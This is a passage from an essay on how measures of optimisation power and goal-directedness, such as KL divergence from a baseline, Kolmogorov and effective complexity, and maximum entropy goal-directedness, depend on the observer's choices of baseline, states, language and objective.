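Baker still found this unsatisfying. He compared it to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, which seems an unlikely starting point for a theory of atoms. Altair answered that the probability only measures how much optimisation there is, just as length measures an object without defining what an object is. He defines optimisation without reference to probability, as a system's state moving up an ordering.

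Another reply in the discussion gives the example of a robot built to tidy a room that you think would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. If the robot succeeds, it has an optimisation power of 11 bits. Those bits come from your belief about the room, not from uncertainty about the robot. If you thought the chance was one in a million, the same robot tidying the same room would score 19.9 bits.

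The reply suggests replacing the belief with a controlled experiment, in which you set up the same mess in two rooms and put the robot in only one of them. I think this is the best available answer to Baker, because how often the rooms end up tidy doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But someone still has to decide what "without the robot" means. The other room could be empty, or it could contain an owner who knows that no robot is coming and tidies up half the time, in which case the robot scores 1 bit.

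Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has a deeper objection to the baseline. In an example he takes from Yudkowsky, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive. Suppose there are ten junctions with three exits each, and only one route reaches the airport. Against a baseline of random turns, your friend's arrival counts as log₂ 3¹⁰ = 15.8 bits. But you expect to reach the airport whichever way your friend turns, so your own model predicts arrival even if the turns are random. If you are 99% sure of arriving, the arrival counts as only 0.01 bits.

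To get the 15.8 bits, you have to forget that your friend is trying to reach the airport while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector" to find the part to forget. The measure could then only be used to check an agent that we had already found.

Demski's objection matters less for the processes we most want to measure. We know which line of AlphaZero's training program updates the weights, so we can delete it, and in Avida we can replace selection with random choice. The objection is much more serious for a system whose optimiser nobody has located, or one that has no separate optimiser to remove.

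### What counts as a different state?

A baseline also requires a list of possible outcomes. One commenter imagines a list in which the laws of physics hold in the best outcome and break in a different way in each of the others. If there are 1,000 others and we count every outcome as equally likely, anything that obeys the laws of physics gets log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits, even if it does nothing. Giving impossible outcomes zero probability would solve this, but the measurement would then depend on our knowledge of physics.

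KL divergence has some protection against a bad choice of states. Renaming the states doesn't change it, and neither does splitting a state into duplicates, provided both distributions divide the state in the same proportions. Merging states can lower the divergence but never raise it. Thermodynamic depth lacks this protection, since adding duplicate states can make it as large as we like.

However, merging states can lower one process's score more than another's, and so reverse their order. With the original choices, the toy process has an excess divergence of 900 bits in case B and 772 bits in case C. Suppose an observer records only whether the last 900 bits could have come from case C's generator. A fraction 2⁻⁷⁷² of all 900-bit strings could have, and every output of case C is one of them, so case C still scores 772 bits. The arbitrary values in case B, like nearly all 900-bit strings,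 almost certainly couldn't have come from the generator, so case B now scores almost zero.

Coarse-graining can also create apparent structure if we measure it by compression, as the jagged borders in the coffee automaton did.

### The description language

Altair thinks that Kolmogorov complexity could be a measure that doesn't depend on beliefs. An ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, which he calls a fact about the territory rather than our maps. He is trying to extend the idea to optimisation, so that a system would be objectively optimised if its Kolmogorov complexity fell.

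Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a number c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x

Here c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters that let each language run the other's programs.

For an ice cube, this hardly matters. Melting adds about 3.8 bits of entropy per molecule, which comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ bits for a cube of 18 grams. No interpreter that anyone would write is remotely that long. (Whether the comparison measures optimisation is another matter, because it would count a pond freezing in winter.)

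For small objects, the constant in the invariance theorem can be larger than any complexity we want to measure. *Effective Complexity* (Müller, Szkoła and Ay, 2024) estimates that an alternating string of 1,000 bits has a complexity of about 10 bits, and a random one about 1,000. If the interpreters are 2,000 bits long, the theorem allows the random string to be the simpler of the two.

A language that does this is easy to design. Suppose the one-bit program 0 prints the 900 arbitrary values from case B, which were copied from coin tosses, and every other program is a 1 followed by a program in some ordinary language. The new language is universal, and it makes every other string at most 1 bit more complex than it is in the ordinary language. But the complexity of the 900 copied values drops from about 900 bits to 1, which makes them simpler than 900 zeros.

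No language can favour many strings in this way, because there are only a few short programs. If the complexities of two objects differ by more than the combined length of the two interpreters, changing the language can't reverse their order. If each interpreter is 2,000 bits long, a gap of more than 4,000 bits is enough. No single output of the toy process is long enough to produce such a gap. But 1,000 outputs of case A take about 900,000 bits to describe, while 1,000 outputs of case B take about 900, so the collection from case A is more complex in either language.

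### Which regularities count?

Gell-Mann and Lloyd's effective complexity, which is meant to count only an object's regularities, also requires the observer to decide which features count as regular. Wiesner and Ladyman note in *Measuring complexity* (2019) that Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves described the measure as subjective for this reason. In 2003, the philosopher James McAllister argued that this subjectivity makes it unsuitable as a measure of information content.

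McAllister treats data about the physical world separately from purely formal strings. He says the effective complexity of physical data depends on what the investigators are interested in. In a century of hourly temperatures, for example, a climatologist may count the slow trend as the regularity and treat the weather as noise, while a heating engineer may count only the difference between day and night.

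For a formal string, he argues that the answer is close to zero, equal to the Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on how we pick out the regular part. We can see all three possibilities in a string of 900 coin tosses:

| Set that describes the regular part | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 900 bits | About 0 | 900 | About 900 |
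| Strings with the same first 300 bits | About 300 | 600 | About 900 |
| Only this string | About 900 | 0 | About 900 |

The totals are the same, so choosing the shortest total description doesn't tell us which set to use.

As *The Science of Murray Gell-Mann* (2019) explains, Gell-Mann and Lloyd had already proposed breaking the tie by choosing, among the models that minimise the total, the one with the shortest description. This rule selects the first row of the table. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) makes the rule precise by requiring that the string be typical of the model and that the total be close to the minimum. Once we have chosen the language and two tolerances, the value is unique.

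But under this rule, a great many strings have a value close to zero, which is McAllister's first possibility. Gell-Mann and Lloyd expected this, and *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes their warning: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" They therefore recommended adding constraints on the model, which let the measure take larger values but have to be chosen by someone.

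Another reply is that effective complexity has no unique value in general but can have one within a properly specified context. That value depends on the investigation as well as the object. I think McAllister is right that effective complexity isn't a property of the string alone, but this more modest quantity may be enough for comparing optimisers if everyone states the context.

### The boundary of the system

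Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons next to each other. One produces the best possible world by your standards, and the other gives you a taco. Pressing the first scores far higher on optimisation power, although both are equally easy to press.

The score depends on whether the machine behind the buttons counts as part of the optimiser. Suppose the best world would come about by chance with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ if there were no machine. The person and the machine together then score 100 bits. If the machine is instead part of the surroundings, someone pressing a button at random would get the best world half the time, so the person scores 1 bit and the other 99 are attributed to the surroundings.

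Altair avoids the boundary by treating optimisation as something a whole system does. He adds that sometimes only part of the system is responsible, and that we can then ask what that part would do in other environments. But to know what an optimiser added, we have to separate it from what was already there.

The observer's computing budget can change the result by just as many bits. An observer who can't try every seed detects none of the 772 bits of excess in case C.

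### Restating the objective

The surplus is whatever the process changed beyond what the objective required, so it depends on how we state the objective. In case B of the toy process, the total change is 1,000 bits, and we can divide it almost any way we like:

| Objective | Required part | Excess divergence in case B |
|---|---|---|
| None (every output scores the same) | 0 bits | 1,000 bits |
| The first 100 bits are all 1 | 100 bits | 900 bits |
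| The first 550 bits are exactly as they turned out | 550 bits | 450 bits |
| The whole output is exactly as it turned out | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

The last row is an example of what we can call the redescription problem. It affects every process, including those with varied outputs. Let p be the baseline and q the distribution that the process produces, and define a new objective by

u(x) = log₂ [q(x)/p(x)]

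The required part of the change came from reweighting the baseline by 2^(βu(x)). With this objective and β = 1, the reweighted baseline is p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x), which is the distribution the process produces, so the excess is zero. (If the process never produces some outcomes, we can give them an arbitrarily low score.) So for any process, there is an objective under which none of the change is excess.

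One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that having a utility function is an uninteresting property because everything has one, including a table, which perfectly achieves the goal of being a table. Another considered defining a ball's utility function by how often it gets stuck in each of several holes, but noted that measuring the ball's optimisation against that function would be circular.

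One remedy is to fix the objective before looking at the result. This works well for artificial systems, because the objective is usually in the program. An experimenter who wrote down "the first 100 bits are all 1" can't later claim to have wanted the other 900 values. If the experimenter had written down all 1,000 values in advance, the surplus would correctly be zero, because the process would have taken those values from its objective.

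Even a written objective leaves room for interpretation. For AlphaZero, we could take the objective to be the full error score, with its penalty for large weights, or just winning at chess. Natural selection is harder because nobody wrote its objective down. We could say it favours organisms that leave more descendants, but that omits everything specific about the environment. If we include the environment in full detail, we may end up describing the organism.

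The other remedy is to count the length of the objective, as we did for orderings chosen after seeing the result. We add the number of bits needed to state the objective to the excess, then use whichever objective gives the smallest sum. If the original objective takes 30 bits to state, the sum in case B is 30 + 900 = 930 bits. Restating the objective as the exact output reduces the excess to zero but makes the objective 900 bits longer, so the sum is still 930.

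The result is less attractive if the surplus is orderly. Suppose the process always fills the last 900 places with zeros. The exact output is then "100 ones followed by 900 zeros", which might take 40 bits to state, so the sum falls from 930 bits to 40. It would also fall if some other short program generated the contents of those 900 places. This remedy therefore preserves arbitrary coin tosses but removes any surplus that has a short description.

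For AlphaZero, we could state the objective as "produce the weights that this training program produces". If the program takes one megabyte, as in the earlier estimate, the objective does too, and the 90 megabytes of weights contain no excess. Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem. We could exclude such objectives by requiring that an observer be able to compute the score quickly, but the measure would then depend on the computing budget. The objective's length also depends on the language used to describe it. In the language that prints case B's values with a one-bit program, restating the objective this way would take very few bits.

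### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that makes the choice of objectives explicit. They start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is calculated in four steps:

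1. Choose which variables are the system's decisions, and a utility function that it might be pursuing.
2. For each level of expected utility that some behaviour could achieve, find the most random behaviour that achieves it.
3. From these, pick the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with random guessing. The score is the average improvement in the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the actual decisions.

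Using the most random behaviour avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it pursues the goal. Including every level of utility allows an incompetent system to count as having a goal.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese on the left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If it scores +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise, the best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. This gives a MEG of 0.28 bits (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figure is 0.19). A mouse that always finds the cheese has a MEG of 1 bit, and one that chooses at random has a MEG of zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 1 bit, because such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident.

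Changing the unit or zero point of the utility function doesn't change a system's score. A system scores zero for any utility function whose value its decisions can't affect.

For a single decision, the predictions in step 2 are a random choice reweighted by the utility of each option. We calculated the required part of a change in the same way, so MEG for a known utility function equals the required part when the baseline is random choice. The toy process scores 100 bits in all three cases if we treat its output as one decision and use the original objective.

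If we don't know the utility function, we can specify a class of them and take the highest score that any member achieves. For the toy process, the class decides almost everything:

| What the utility function may depend on | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the first 100 bits are all 1 | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| The first 110 bits | 100 bits | 110 bits | About 100 bits |
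| The whole output | 100 bits | 1,000 bits | 872 bits |

In the last row, each score equals the total divergence from the baseline because the class now includes the objective that fits the process perfectly. This is the redescription problem again. MacDermott and colleagues make the same point about language models. If the class is rich enough, any system that always makes the same decisions in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for goals about its own actions, so scoring a language model on goals about the text it writes wouldn't tell us much.

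The paper avoids the trivial result by using utility functions that depend on something other than the actions, such as the state of the world, and mentions penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. A system may also look aimless if the variables we choose leave out what it is optimising.

MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew it off course. They enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, and scored the best behaviour for each version. As the goal got easier, the score for the true objective fell. When they instead searched a class of utility functions represented by a small neural network, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked strongly directed towards a narrower goal than the one it had.

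That gap is close to what we mean by surplus. Subtracting the score for the known objective from the best score in the class leaves the part of the behaviour that looks directed at something more specific than the objective. With the widest class, the toy process gives 0, 900 and 772 bits, the same as its excess divergence. With a narrower class, only some of the excess counts. So a class could exclude copied coin tosses if none of its members could express a preference for them, but whoever chose the class would have decided in advance what counts as structure.

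MEG is also sensitive to the situations in which we observe a system. Two agents with almost identical behaviour can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to spend their time in different places. A search through a class of utility functions may also miss the best one, in which case its result is only a lower bound on MEG.

### Measurement within a stated frame

Perhaps none of this dependence is a problem, as long as we state our choices. Velocity also depends on a choice, the frame of reference, but anyone who uses the same frame will get the same answer. A passenger who walks forwards at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a velocity of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground.

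The comparison is a good one for some of the choices. Velocity has a rule for converting between frames, and so does KL divergence when we change the baseline from p₁ to p₂:

D(q‖p₂) = D(q‖p₁) + Σ q(x) log₂ [p₁(x)/p₂(x)]

For the robot that always tidies the room, the divergence is 11 bits if the chance of a tidy room without it is 1/2,048. Changing the baseline to an owner who tidies half the time adds log₂ [(1/2,048)/(1/2)] = −10 bits, which leaves 1 bit. Two observers who disagree about the baseline can therefore see exactly why their scores differ. Changing the objective is similar, because it divides the same total divergence differently.

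Nobody knows a conversion rule for other choices. The invariance theorem limits how much a string's complexity can differ between two languages, but it doesn't give the difference for a particular string. We also can't calculate a faster computer's results from a slower one's.

At everyday speeds, observers who disagree about every velocity still agree about the differences between velocities. The walking passenger moves forwards 5 km/h faster than the seated ones in every frame. If observers also agreed on comparisons between optimisers, we could tolerate their disagreement about the number of bits.

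Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" suggests why some comparisons might hold whichever model the observer uses. He considers images of 900 dots, made by printing a row of black squares and then adding different amounts of noise. On his account, a pattern is real if the image has a description shorter than a list of all its dots, even if nobody has found that description. Two people can describe the same image using different patterns, one accepting more errors for a simpler description, and both patterns can be real.

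In an image where 10% of the dots are wrong, specifying the errors takes about 422 bits. If the rule for the squares takes another 50, the description has 472 bits instead of 900. An observer can ignore that saving but can't create one like it for most images. This supports the view that structure can be objective even though observers choose which structure to track. But the argument has the same weakness as Kolmogorov complexity for small objects. If 25% of the dots are wrong, the errors take 730 bits and the saving is only about 120, which a change of description language could easily remove.

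We can test the toy process by asking whether its cases keep their order when the observer changes. These are the scores for excess divergence:

| Observer's choices | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original choices | 0 bits | 900 bits | 772 bits |
| Records only whether the last 900 bits could have come from the generator | 0 bits | About 0 bits | 772 bits |
| Uses case B's exact output as the objective | About 100 bits | 0 bits | About 872 bits |
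| Uses each process without selection as its baseline, with the fixed values and generator already in place | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

No ordering of the cases holds for every observer. Even case A, which replaces only the bits that the objective rewards, has more surplus than case B in the third row, because its 100 leading ones do almost nothing to achieve the new objective. Some of these observers are unreasonable, and we could exclude the third by fixing the objective in advance. But the last one is reasonable, since a neutral control is the obvious baseline for finding out what selection contributed.

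Measurements on real systems have depended somewhat less on the observer's model. The two ways of estimating epiplexity mostly ranked similar datasets in the same order, and description length rose and fell during grokking at several tolerances. But these observers had a lot in common. Both estimates of epiplexity used neural networks trained by gradient descent, and an observer that simply ran the rules of the three cellular automata would have found almost no difference between the automata.
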